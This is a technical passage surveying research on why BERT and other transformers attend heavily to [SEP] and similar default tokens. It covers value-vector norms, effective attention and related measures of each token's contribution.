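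The gradient evidence consists of averages for each of the twelve layers. Attention to [SEP] rises at the depth where its gradient falls, but many other properties of a network also change with depth. A more telling test would be whether, within a layer, the heads that attend most to [SEP] also have the smallest gradients for it. The gradient plot has one line each for [SEP], for periods and commas, and for other tokens, but no separate line for [CLS]. Clark and colleagues draw their conclusion only for [SEP], so extending the no-op reading to [CLS] and punctuation was an analogy at this stage.

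Researchers have since compared individual heads in generative language models, where the first token usually takes the place of [SEP]. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each head's average attention to the start token with the accuracy lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when that head is removed. It reports that removing the heads with high attention to this token consistently had minimal impact.

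The closest counterpart to the claim about head 8-10 comes from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), which examines one head of the language model Llama 2-7B on two kinds of text. The head's attention varies on program code from GitHub but settles on the first token on Wikipedia text. Setting the head's value vectors to zero makes the model's predictions much worse on code but not on Wikipedia text. This intervention, which Clark and colleagues did not perform on head 8-10, shows that the head contributes little where it appears idle, although it tests only one head.

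Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested all the heads of 14 language models. They compared twelve ways of identifying idle heads on each input and set the outputs of those heads to zero. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU within one percentage point of the original. For most models, the length of a head's output relative to others in its layer identified idle heads best. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token missed idle heads amounting to more than 7% on average. Heavy attention to a default token is a useful but incomplete sign of a no-op, since a head can also produce a short output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

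### Null tokens and sentinels in earlier models

The idea of giving attention a default target when nothing is relevant is older than BERT. Traditional translation systems linked words to their counterparts in the other language and used an artificial [NULL] for words that had none. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which introduced attention into translation, lists not needing [NULL] as an advantage of its method.

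Designers soon restored the option of attending to no particular word. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) places a "NULL" token before each sentence. *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2016) adds a "sentinel" vector to the encoded document so that the model need not attend to any particular word. This vector is learned in training and does not depend on the document, so attending to it adds a constant vector, scaled by the attention weight.

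Other sentinels carry information. *Knowing When to Look* (2016) describes an image-captioning model that can attend to regions of the image or to a sentinel recalculated at each step. *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, 2017) proposes a sentinel for translation because some output words have no counterpart in the source. *Attention Strategies for Multi-Source Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) builds the sentinel from the state of the decoder, the part that writes the translation, and includes it in the same softmax as the source words. When the decoder attends to this sentinel, it relies on what it has already written. In a Transformer, the residual connection already supplies that information, so a fallback token only has to add nothing.

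Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, found a similar fallback that nobody had designed. Their model translated English subtitles into Russian and could attend to the previous sentence for context. It attended mostly to that sentence's start and end markers, and they suggested that it had learned to do this as a way to take no information from the context. It attended to the context's words most when translating "it", followed by words such as "yours" and "yes". The Russian for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in the previous sentence. The model also had a gate that could scale down the context, but the gate acted on the combined output of the heads, so it could not silence a single head.

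Researchers who found similar patterns did not always interpret them as no-ops. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, took higher-layer attention to the end of the sentence as a sign that the model was searching for long-distance relations. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, described translation heads that attend almost exclusively to the final punctuation mark, but did not interpret them as idle. In the same month as Clark and colleagues, Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, reported that GPT-2 directs 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention", assumed that heads default to it when no relevant token is available, and excluded it from their analysis.

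Translation also offers the kind of count that is missing for head 8-10. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied how a German-English decoder attends to the source sentence. They counted how often a word of the translation gave more than half of its attention to the source's end marker or final punctuation mark:

| Type of word in the translation | Share attending mainly to the final tokens |
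|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "by" and "for") | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Numerals | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

A decoder can often predict a preposition from the words it has just written, but it has to get a number from the source. The order of the table therefore largely fits the idea that attention goes to a fallback token when a word needs little from the source, although the auxiliary verbs at the bottom fit less obviously. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also trained the model five times from different random starting points. In four runs the end marker had value vectors close to zero, and in the fifth the final punctuation mark did. They take this as support for Clark and colleagues' hypothesis. It also suggests that the choice of fallback token is partly arbitrary.

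A follow-up, *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), finds that the more a decoder attends to the end marker, the larger the share of the result that comes through the residual connection. The correlation is high in almost every layer. It largely follows from the end marker's near-zero value vector, because attention to the marker leaves less for the source words, so the source adds less and the residual share grows. The correlation confirms that the decoder skips the source in these cases, but the evidence that it does so when the source is not needed comes from the counts by word type.

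## Why a large weight can contribute little: the size of the value vectors

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by an attention weight, so a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT. They found that [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation contribute much less than their weights suggest, because heads that attend heavily to these tokens tend to have short vectors for them. This is more direct evidence for the no-op reading than Clark and colleagues had, and it favours a near-zero update over a constant one. The strength of this evidence depends on how well a vector's length indicates its effect.

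### From weights to contributions

A head's output for token i is the sum of the vectors α_ij f(x_j), one for each token j, where f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O is the token's transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of α_ij f(x_j) as the token's contribution. They use the ordinary Euclidean norm, written ‖ ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Attention weights are never negative, so the contribution is a simple product:

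‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose a head updating "umbrella" gives a weight of 0.9 to [SEP], whose transformed vector has length 0.5, and 0.1 to "need", whose transformed vector has length 5. [SEP] contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and "need" contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. An attention map would show nine times as much weight on [SEP] as on "need", although "need" contributes slightly more.

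*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) makes the same point and suggests that forcing all value vectors to the same length would have made attention weights safe to interpret directly. This would also have removed a head's easiest way to do nothing, because no token could have a value vector near zero.

In a whole layer, token j adds the sum of twelve such vectors, one from each head. This sum can be shorter than the twelve vectors' combined length, because vectors from different heads can partly cancel.

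### How much the lengths vary

Kobayashi and colleagues ran uncased BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences released by Clark and colleagues, averaging 122 tokens each. For each head they calculated the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22, so a typical transformed vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the average for its head. The extremes are much further apart. Lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in head 2-4, where they varied most, and from 1.35 to 6.15 in head 2-7, where they varied least.

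A 22% spread in length does not rule out a [SEP] vector short enough to offset its very large attention weights. The coefficient of variation covers all tokens, and only three of the 122 in a typical input are special tokens. If those three had transformed vectors of zero and all the other vectors were equally long, the coefficient would be only 0.16. The average spread therefore shows that lengths differ enough to be worth measuring, but it is weak evidence about the lengths for [SEP] and [CLS].

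Most of the spread comes from the transformation f. The lengths of the input vectors have an average coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because layer normalization at the end of the previous layer evens them out. The transformation stretches some directions more than others. In each head that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the largest stretching factor was at least 1.8 times the smallest.

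A value vector has only 64 coordinates, so a head discards at least 704 of the 768 dimensions of its input. Two tokens with equally long input vectors can therefore have transformed vectors of very different lengths. The same token can also have a short transformed vector in one head and a long one in another. For attention to [SEP] to be a no-op, its transformed vector needs to be very short only in the heads that use [SEP] as a default.

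### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation received large attention weights, much as in Clark and colleagues' study, but generally contributed little. They conclude that BERT does perform a no-op by attending to [SEP]. Their result may also explain the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found, since a short transformed vector can cause a small gradient.

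However, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the total contributions of each type of token, and nearly nine tenths of the tokens were neither special tokens nor periods or commas. The words together contribute far more than the two [SEP] tokens, but this does not show that a single [SEP] contributes less than a typical word.

In an invented 128-token input, each of two [SEP] tokens gets a weight of 0.25 and has a transformed vector of length 0.5. The other 126 tokens share the remaining half of the attention equally, and each has a transformed vector of length 5. The [SEP] tokens contribute 0.25 in total and the others 2.5, ten times as much. But each [SEP] contributes 0.125, about six times as much as any other single token.

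To see how large weights end up as small contributions, Kobayashi and colleagues correlated the weight on a token with the length of its transformed vector:

| Token type | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1. For [SEP], higher attention weights clearly go with shorter value vectors, while ordinary tokens show almost no relationship. The relationship is much weaker for [CLS] and punctuation than for [SEP], so the no-op interpretation has less support for those tokens.

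Heat maps of all 144 heads show the same pattern for [SEP]. Most heads combine a high weight with a short vector, or a low weight with a long one. Clark and colleagues averaged over each layer, so their results could not show this for individual heads. Some heads may still attend heavily to [SEP] and also have a long vector for it.

A strong negative correlation between weight and length does not by itself mean that the contributions are small. If the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.9 while the length fell only from 5 to 4, the correlation would be perfectly negative, yet the contribution would rise from 0.05 to 3.6. The evidence that [SEP] contributes little comes from the measured contributions, and the correlation only describes how this happens. The correlation also pools raw lengths from all heads, although a length of 1 may be short in one head and normal in another.

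The paper's main text describes these as correlations between the weight and ‖f(x)‖, but its appendix describes them as correlations between the weight and the weighted length, ‖αf(x)‖. The main text is very probably right. The weighted length includes the weight as a factor, and weights vary far more than lengths do, so its correlation with the weight should be strongly positive for ordinary tokens, not −0.06.

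The appendix also describes averaging each token's weight over all the tokens that attend to it, but the published counts don't fit this. With one [CLS] in each of 992 sequences and 144 heads, averaging would leave about 143,000 values for [CLS]. The paper lists 17.4 million, about 122 times as many, which matches counting every attending token separately. The transformed vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so each vector's length appears about 122 times in the data, and there is much less independent evidence than the counts suggest.

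### Frequent tokens have shorter vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that short vectors might reduce the contribution of all very common tokens in BERT, not just [SEP] and punctuation. They ranked words by frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, with rank 1 for the most common. Then they averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads.

The correlation between frequency rank and length was 0.75, so rarer words have longer transformed vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. When special tokens, periods and commas were excluded, the correlation with length was still 0.69, so those tokens do not account for the effect. The correlation with weight rose to 0.28, so among the remaining words the rarer ones also get somewhat more attention.

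Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that BERT limits the influence of common, uninformative words through the length of their vectors, not through their attention weights. Discounting these words makes sense for masked-word prediction because common function words provide little information about which word is missing. But the correlation between word frequency and vector length does not show that frequency causes the short vectors, since common words also differ from rare ones in grammar and meaning.

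This raises a rival explanation for the result on [SEP]. Its vector might be short simply because it is common, whether or not any head uses it as a default. Two of Kobayashi and colleagues' other findings count against frequency as the whole explanation:

- [SEP] is equally common in every head's input, so frequency cannot explain why its vector tends to be short in the heads that attend to it most.
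- In a vocabulary of about 30,000, the period ranks 2nd, the comma 3rd, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. Yet the link between weight and length is much stronger for [SEP] than for periods and commas.

Frequency may still help determine which tokens become defaults, because a token whose transformed vectors are already short in most heads needs less change to serve as one. Puccetti and colleagues' retraining experiments tied BERT's outlier dimensions to token frequency, which is compatible with this explanation, but they did not measure the length of transformed vectors.

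### A check against human word alignments

Nobody knows the correct contribution of each token in BERT, so researchers can't directly check whether vector lengths measure it better than attention weights. Translation allows a partial check, because people can mark which source word corresponds to which word of the translation.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer. They paired each English word with the German word that had either the highest attention weight or the largest contribution. They scored the pairs by alignment error rate, which is 0 if the pairs match the human ones perfectly, and averaged the scores over five training runs.

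A decoder reads the last word it wrote and then predicts the next one, so its attention could reflect either word. If it has just read "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the earlier layers attend to "ein" and heads in the later layers to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues tested both ways of matching:

| Layer and matching | Error using weights | Error using contributions |
|---|---|---|
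| Best layer, word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Best layer, word about to be written | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Average over layers, word just read | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Average over layers, word about to be written | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Contributions gave more accurate word alignments than attention weights in every comparison. For scale, the dedicated alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had errors of 28.4 and 21.0. In a second model with eight heads per layer, using contributions instead of weights reduced the error in the best layer from 38.7 to 26.3 for the word just read.

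Much of the improvement comes from discounting the end-of-sentence marker, which, like [SEP] in BERT, often receives heavy attention but has a short transformed vector. If an English word gives a weight of 0.6 to the marker and 0.3 to the right German word, the largest weight is on the marker, which Kobayashi and colleagues counted as finding no counterpart. The German word can still make the larger contribution because the marker's vector is short.

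They suspect that earlier studies left the marker out when they extracted alignments. Leaving it out would fix this type of error without using vector lengths, so the gain over weights might be smaller against that baseline. The contributions in the table have another advantage, because Kobayashi and colleagues combined the heads of a layer by adding their vectors before taking the length. Vectors from different heads can therefore cancel, whereas weights can only add up.

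A large contribution is not always meaningful. For the word just read, the layer with the largest average contribution also had the lowest alignment error, 25.0. For the word about to be written, the layer chosen in the same way had an error of 83.0, about twice that of the best layer. Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain this difference.

### Short vectors, cancellation and sensitive directions

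Some heads may have no token whose transformed vector is short enough to produce a near-zero update. In head 2-7, the shortest transformed vector in the whole dataset had length 1.35 and the longest 6.15. If this head put 95% of its attention on the shortest one, that token would contribute a vector of length 1.28. The remaining tokens could cancel at most 5% of 6.15, or 0.31. The head's output would then have a length of at least 0.97, about a quarter of the average length of the head's transformed vectors. This head may not use a default token at all, but the example shows that heavy attention to the shortest available vector does not always bring a head's output close to zero.

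The output also depends on the directions of the contributions, which their lengths don't capture. In the first example, [SEP] contributed 0.45 and "need" 0.50. The output has length 0.95 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.67 if they are at right angles, and 0.05 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions have the same lengths in all three cases, but only the last case is close to a no-op.

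Direction matters especially when a head spreads some of its attention over many tokens. In the 128-token example, the ordinary tokens contributed 2.5 in total, but their sum has that length only if all 126 vectors point the same way. If they are all at right angles, the sum has a length of 0.22. The sum of the two [SEP] vectors has a length of 0.25 if they point the same way. In that case, the [SEP] tokens would affect the head's output slightly more than the ordinary tokens, even though their total contribution looked ten times smaller.

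There is evidence for this concern in the early layers. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, found that the vectors tokens add to an attention block there have nearly random directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, this means most of them are nearly perpendicular to one another. They also object to the Euclidean norm because it squares each coordinate, so a few outlier dimensions can dominate the result.

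An alternative to ranking tokens by the norms of their vectors is to measure how close each token's vector is to the block's output, using the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. A closer vector counts as a larger contribution. To compare the two approaches, researchers removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. For BERT on the SST-2 sentiment task, it fell by an average of 0.30 with a distance-based ranking and 0.13 with a norm-based one. This comparison used Euclidean distance instead of absolute differences, so the gain came from taking direction into account and not from the treatment of outliers.

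This measure has its own drawback for identifying no-ops. It assigns a contribution of zero to any vector that is further from the output than the zero vector is, so a token that counteracts the others gets the same score as one that adds nothing.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep the two cases apart. They multiply three factors:

contribution weight = α_ij × (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖output_i‖) × cos θ

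Here θ is the angle between the token's transformed vector and the head's output. The contribution weights for one updated token add up to 1, and a negative weight means that a token opposes the output. In the example with two opposing vectors, "need" has a contribution weight of 10 and [SEP] has one of −9. The [SEP] vector is nearly as long as the vector for "need" and cancels most of it, so the head adds almost nothing.

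Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that in generative language models, the first token, which serves as the attention sink, has a value vector that points away from those of the other tokens. They describe this token as actively suppressing information, not merely absorbing spare attention. If [SEP] works the same way in some BERT heads, a norm-based analysis would miss part of the no-op, because it would count the opposing vector as an ordinary contribution. Their study does not include BERT, and their main comparison of importance measures leaves out the sink tokens.

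A short vector can also have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of length added in one direction and does not change in another. A vector of length 0.45 in the first direction raises the loss by 0.9, while a vector of length 5 in the second has no effect. Clark and colleagues' gradient test takes this sensitivity into account, so it complements the norms. Both measures are small for [SEP] in BERT's middle and upper layers, which is stronger evidence against a large effect than either result alone.

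### What broader measures add

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended their method to the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows the heads. Others later included the rest of the layer.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the layer's second normalization to the analysis and combined the results across layers to estimate how much each input token influences the final [CLS] vector. It compared the resulting token ranking with one based on gradients, which estimate how strongly the model's answer depends on each token.

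Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) used an intervention called value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To find out how much token i draws on token j in a given layer, they set token j's value vector to zero in all heads and measured how much the layer's output for token i changed. The attention weights stay the same, so zeroing the value vector of [SEP] removes what [SEP] adds without shifting its share of the attention to other tokens.

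They tested their method on sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". A good measure should show that the masked position draws on "pictures". Raw attention weights identified such words less well than random scores did, and norm-based contributions were a clear improvement.

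Both studies compared raw weights and norms with their own measure. All the figures below are rank correlations, and higher is better:

| Comparison | Raw weights | Norms | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking, sentiment (SST-2) | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.77 (GlobEnc) |
| Gradient ranking, inference (MNLI) | −0.06 | 0.47 | 0.78 (GlobEnc) |
| Gradient ranking, hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.72 (GlobEnc) |
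| How well each layer encodes singular or plural | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.65 (value zeroing) |
| Effect of blanking out each input token | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 (value zeroing) |

Norms do better than raw weights in every row, so the advantage that Kobayashi and colleagues found in translation also holds for BERT. The broader measures do better still. In GlobEnc, most of the extra gain comes from including the residual connection. The last row is the most direct test of influence on the model's answer, and even value zeroing reaches only 0.26 there. The gradient rankings are also an imperfect standard, because Mohebbi and colleagues found gradient-based scores unreliable for individual layers, though better for the model as a whole.

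These studies contain less evidence about the special tokens. Modarressi and colleagues show two film-review sentences in which [CLS] draws mostly on itself in the first few layers and on words such as "meaningful" and "waste" in later layers. This resembles the heavy attention to [CLS] in BERT's early layers, but their measure includes the residual connection, which carries the old [CLS] vector forward even if the attention heads add nothing.

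Mohebbi and colleagues give an example in which attention-based scores favour [CLS], while value zeroing favours the subject of the sentence. They call [CLS] idle because fine-tuning scored only the masked word, which means the task did not use the final [CLS] vector. Other tokens could still have drawn on [CLS] in earlier layers.

Value zeroing cannot identify a constant update either. If [SEP] adds the same long vector in every text, removing that vector will greatly change the layer's output, even though it carries no information about the text. Replacing the value vector with its average over many texts would be a better test, because this keeps the constant update and removes only the part that varies between texts.

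### Where to count the bias

How much [SEP] contributes also depends on a choice of bookkeeping. As with the gradients, it matters whether the shared bias term, b_V W_O, stays inside the transformed vectors or stands on its own:

output_i = b_V W_O + α_i1 x_1 W_V W_O + … + α_in x_n W_V W_O

Listing the bias separately, instead of including it in each token's transformed vector, changes the tokens' contributions but not the head's output. Suppose the bias has length 3 and [SEP]'s transformed vector is exactly zero with the bias included, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis. [SEP] then contributes nothing at any weight. If the bias is listed separately, [SEP]'s vector is the exact opposite of the bias. At a weight of 0.9, its contribution has length 2.7 and cancels 90% of the constant that the head would otherwise add.

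The choice doesn't affect whether a head leaves a token unchanged, because that depends only on the total. It does affect the claim that [SEP] itself is passive, because in the second version the head's output is small because the [SEP] vector cancels the head's bias.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem with a method that splits each vector in BERT into parts that come from different input tokens and carries these parts through every layer to the final classifier. Biases belong to no particular token, but leaving them out gave [SEP] a disproportionately large share of the credit for the model's answers. Including them corrected this.

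That would be expected if [SEP]'s contribution largely cancels the biases. But DecompX covers the biases of the whole network, including the feed-forward layers, so the result can't be attributed to b_V alone. The correction also depends on how the method divides each bias among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues give a larger share to tokens whose vectors are long and closely aligned with the bias, in the same or the opposite direction, and they acknowledge that other rules are possible.

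The method ranks ordinary words well. On SST-2, masking the words it rated most important cut BERT's accuracy to 40.8% on average, compared with 67.1% for GlobEnc. The masking experiments could not test its low score for [SEP], because the special tokens have to stay in the input. The researchers presumed that [SEP] has little influence and treated the lower score as an improvement.

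## Attention weights that cannot affect the output

When a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT-base), many different attention patterns can give the head exactly the same output, so part of the pattern has no effect. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed that part from BERT's attention weights, which eliminated most of the attention to [SEP]. This supports the no-op reading with evidence based on linear algebra rather than vector lengths, though the method also has weaknesses.

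### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head has two dimensions instead of 64 and draws on three tokens with these transformed vectors:

- "need": (2, 0)
- "umbrella": (0, 2)
- [SEP]: (1, 1)

Weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give an output of (1, 1), and so do weights of 0.50, 0.50 and 0. The two attention maps would look very different, but the rest of the network would receive the same vector.

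This works because three vectors in two dimensions are always linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, adds up to zero. Here, "need" plus "umbrella" minus twice [SEP] is zero, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged.

### The null space in BERT

For a text of n tokens, the transformed vectors f(x_j) form the rows of a matrix T. The head's output for one updated token is aT, where a is the list of that token's n weights. Each row of T is a value vector of 64 numbers multiplied by the same matrix W_O, so the rank of T (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64, even though each row has 768 numbers.

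The left null space of T contains every list of n numbers z for which zT = 0. Its dimension is

n − rank(T) ≥ n − 64

A 128-token input therefore has a null space of at least 64 dimensions. For an input of 64 tokens or fewer, the null space normally contains only the zero vector.

The new weights a + z must also be ones that softmax could produce, so they must be positive and sum to 1. The sum stays at 1 only if z sums to zero, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least 63 for a 128-token input. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of z keeps them positive. Valid alternatives therefore exist for any input of 66 or more tokens, and Brunner and colleagues call the weights "not identifiable" because the output does not determine them. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the weights can change only slightly because those on the other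 tokens are already close to zero.

In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for long-context language models and use it to argue that heads should attend to only a few tokens. In one test, Qwen3.5-27B nearly matched its normal scores on a long-context benchmark with attention limited to four selected tokens plus 64 attention sinks. The researchers always kept the sinks, so the test does not show that a model can do without its default tokens.

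Non-identifiability applies to ordinary words as well as to [SEP]. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors in 64 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 65 of them. In a 128-token text, an attention head could therefore give zero weight to at least 63 tokens without changing its output, and these could be ordinary words.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues get a unique answer by splitting the weights into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it. The second part is the effective attention:

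effective attention = a − (projection of a onto the null space of T)

In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, 1/3 for each token. The weight on [SEP] falls from 0.90 to 0.33 in one case and rises from 0 to 0.33 in the other.

Effective attention also has the smallest sum of squares of any set of weights that gives the same output. Squaring penalizes concentrated weights, so the method tends to flatten peaks on any token. If T has rank 64 and a head puts all its attention on one of 128 tokens, the effective weight on that token is 0.5 when averaged over all 128 choices of token. A drop of about half would therefore not be specific to [SEP].

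### What happens to the special tokens

Brunner and colleagues ran uncased BERT-base on the Wikipedia samples from Clark and colleagues. Raw and effective attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as inputs got longer.

In the layer averages, the peak for [SEP] in the middle layers also disappeared, as did the sharp peak for punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Periods and commas generally received more effective attention than [CLS] or [SEP]. [SEP] receives more than half of the raw attention in the middle layers, so even halving it would leave a clear peak. Ordinary flattening is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, effective weights can be negative, so a low average over heads could hide large positive and negative weights that cancel.

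Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Its raw attention was mostly on [CLS], [SEP] and nearby tokens. In the effective weights, the attention to [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared, and a link appeared between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away that referred to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one example.

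Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran a larger comparison. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and sorted raw and effective attention maps with the image classifier from Kovaleva and colleagues. The table combines the two classes with vertical stripes:

| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
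| RTE (inference) | 43.1% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 46.7% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 43.1% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 37.3% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

Stripes became much rarer on every task except SST-2. The raw results for RTE and QNLI are identical in four of the classifier's five categories, which may be a copying error. The classifier was also trained on raw maps, so it may be less reliable on effective maps.

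In a second test, which did not need the classifier, Sun and Marasović measured how much attention each type of token receives when the last layer updates [CLS]. With raw weights, [SEP] was among the two most attended types on every task except QNLI. With effective weights, it was in the top two only on SST-2. Punctuation also received less attention, while nouns, pronouns and verbs received more.

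[CLS] received about as much effective attention as raw attention, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested. This also held for attention from other tokens to [CLS], in all layers and heads. Sun and Marasović note that [SEP] is associated with pretraining and [CLS] only with fine-tuning. But BERT's pretraining also uses [CLS], for next-sentence prediction, so this distinction cannot fully explain why the two tokens differ.

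### Short inputs and padding

The large changes on MRPC, where the share of striped maps fell by nearly two thirds, are surprising because its inputs are short. They average 58 tokens in the development set that Brunner and colleagues used, and the longest has 92. For many of them, effective attention should equal raw attention, and even the longest should have a null space of only about 28 dimensions.

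Padding is a likely reason. Programs often add filler tokens to make all inputs equally long. McCormick (2020) explains that a mask keeps these tokens from influencing how BERT processes the text, but they remain in all the calculations. Sun and Marasović define n as the maximum input length, which was 128 in their experiments. If they included the padding vectors in T, the null space would have at least 64 dimensions even for a short sentence. The projection could then move weight from [SEP] to padding, which the real head cannot attend to.

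Padding does not explain the whole pattern. SST-2 consists of short single sentences and should contain the most padding, but its attention maps changed least. The Wikipedia results are more reliable evidence about [SEP] because those inputs are long enough to need little or no padding.

### Whether a head could produce the alternatives

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that the proof accounts only for how a head uses its weights, not for how it computes them. A head computes its attention scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers each, so the matrix of scores for a whole text has rank at most 64. Any alternative attention pattern must also come from a score matrix within that limit.

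To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder to classify film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens they used, they constructed 1,000 alternative attention patterns that were valid probabilities and gave the same output. Every pattern required a score matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it. Because they generated the patterns at random, the test does not rule out alternatives that the head could produce, and they still consider attention weights prone to non-uniqueness.

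Their objection weakens the claim that a head could have attended elsewhere and produced the same output. It does not affect the calculation of effective attention, because the part of the attention weights in the null space adds nothing to the output, even if the head could not have produced the remaining weights on their own.

They also propose a design that removes most of the null space. Giving each head value vectors of 512 numbers made the weights identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, this version was more accurate than the standard one on all ten classification datasets they tried, perhaps because it had more parameters.

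### Restoring weights that sum to 1

Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not shares of attention. Brunner and colleagues argue that the signs may be informative and that a head's weights need not be probabilities to be useful. They considered requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, but the weights would then include parts that do not affect the output.

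In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) define "efficient attention", which removes only the component of the attention weights that lies in the null space and has entries summing to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but the proof is wrong. For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their transformed vectors, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.03. The efficient weights give the same output and sum to 1, but they are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

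The sum constraint can also make the no-op reappear in the attention map. Suppose the [SEP] vector in the first example is (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), with a weight of 0.90. Effective attention sets that weight to zero because the vector adds nothing to the output, but efficient attention leaves it at 0.90 because no other weights that sum to 1 give the same output.

Efficient attention does not depend on where one counts the shared bias b_V W_O, since a change in weights that sums to zero cannot change the total bias. Naim and Asher do not mention this advantage. Ordinary effective attention can depend on this choice, and the formula for T in Brunner and colleagues' paper leaves the bias out. Naim and Asher tested their method on simpler attention models, not on BERT, so their results provide no evidence about [SEP].

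### Redundant weights and small contributions

A token's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to the output, while effective attention depends on whether other tokens' vectors could produce the same output. The first example can show the difference if the weights stay at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and only the length of the [SEP] vector changes. Each word's contribution then stays at 0.10.

| Length of [SEP] vector | Contribution of [SEP] | Effective weight on [SEP] | Effective weight on each word |
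|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 14.14 | 12.73 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

In the third row, [SEP] supplies most of the output but has only a third of the effective attention, because the two words could easily replace it. A token can therefore lose effective attention and still add a lot to the output. In the last row, [SEP] keeps nearly all its weight because the words would need very large weights to replace its long vector. A long constant vector from [SEP] would also tend to keep its effective weight, so the disappearance of the [SEP] peak fits a near-zero update better than a constant one.

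Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention depends on text length and treats each weight as either cancelled or not, regardless of the vectors' norms. This is a serious problem for short texts. In the twelve-token umbrella sentence, a [SEP] vector of exactly zero would lose all its effective weight, while one with a norm of 0.001 would normally keep all of it. The objection is weaker for long texts, where the effective weight changes gradually with the vector's norm, as the table shows.

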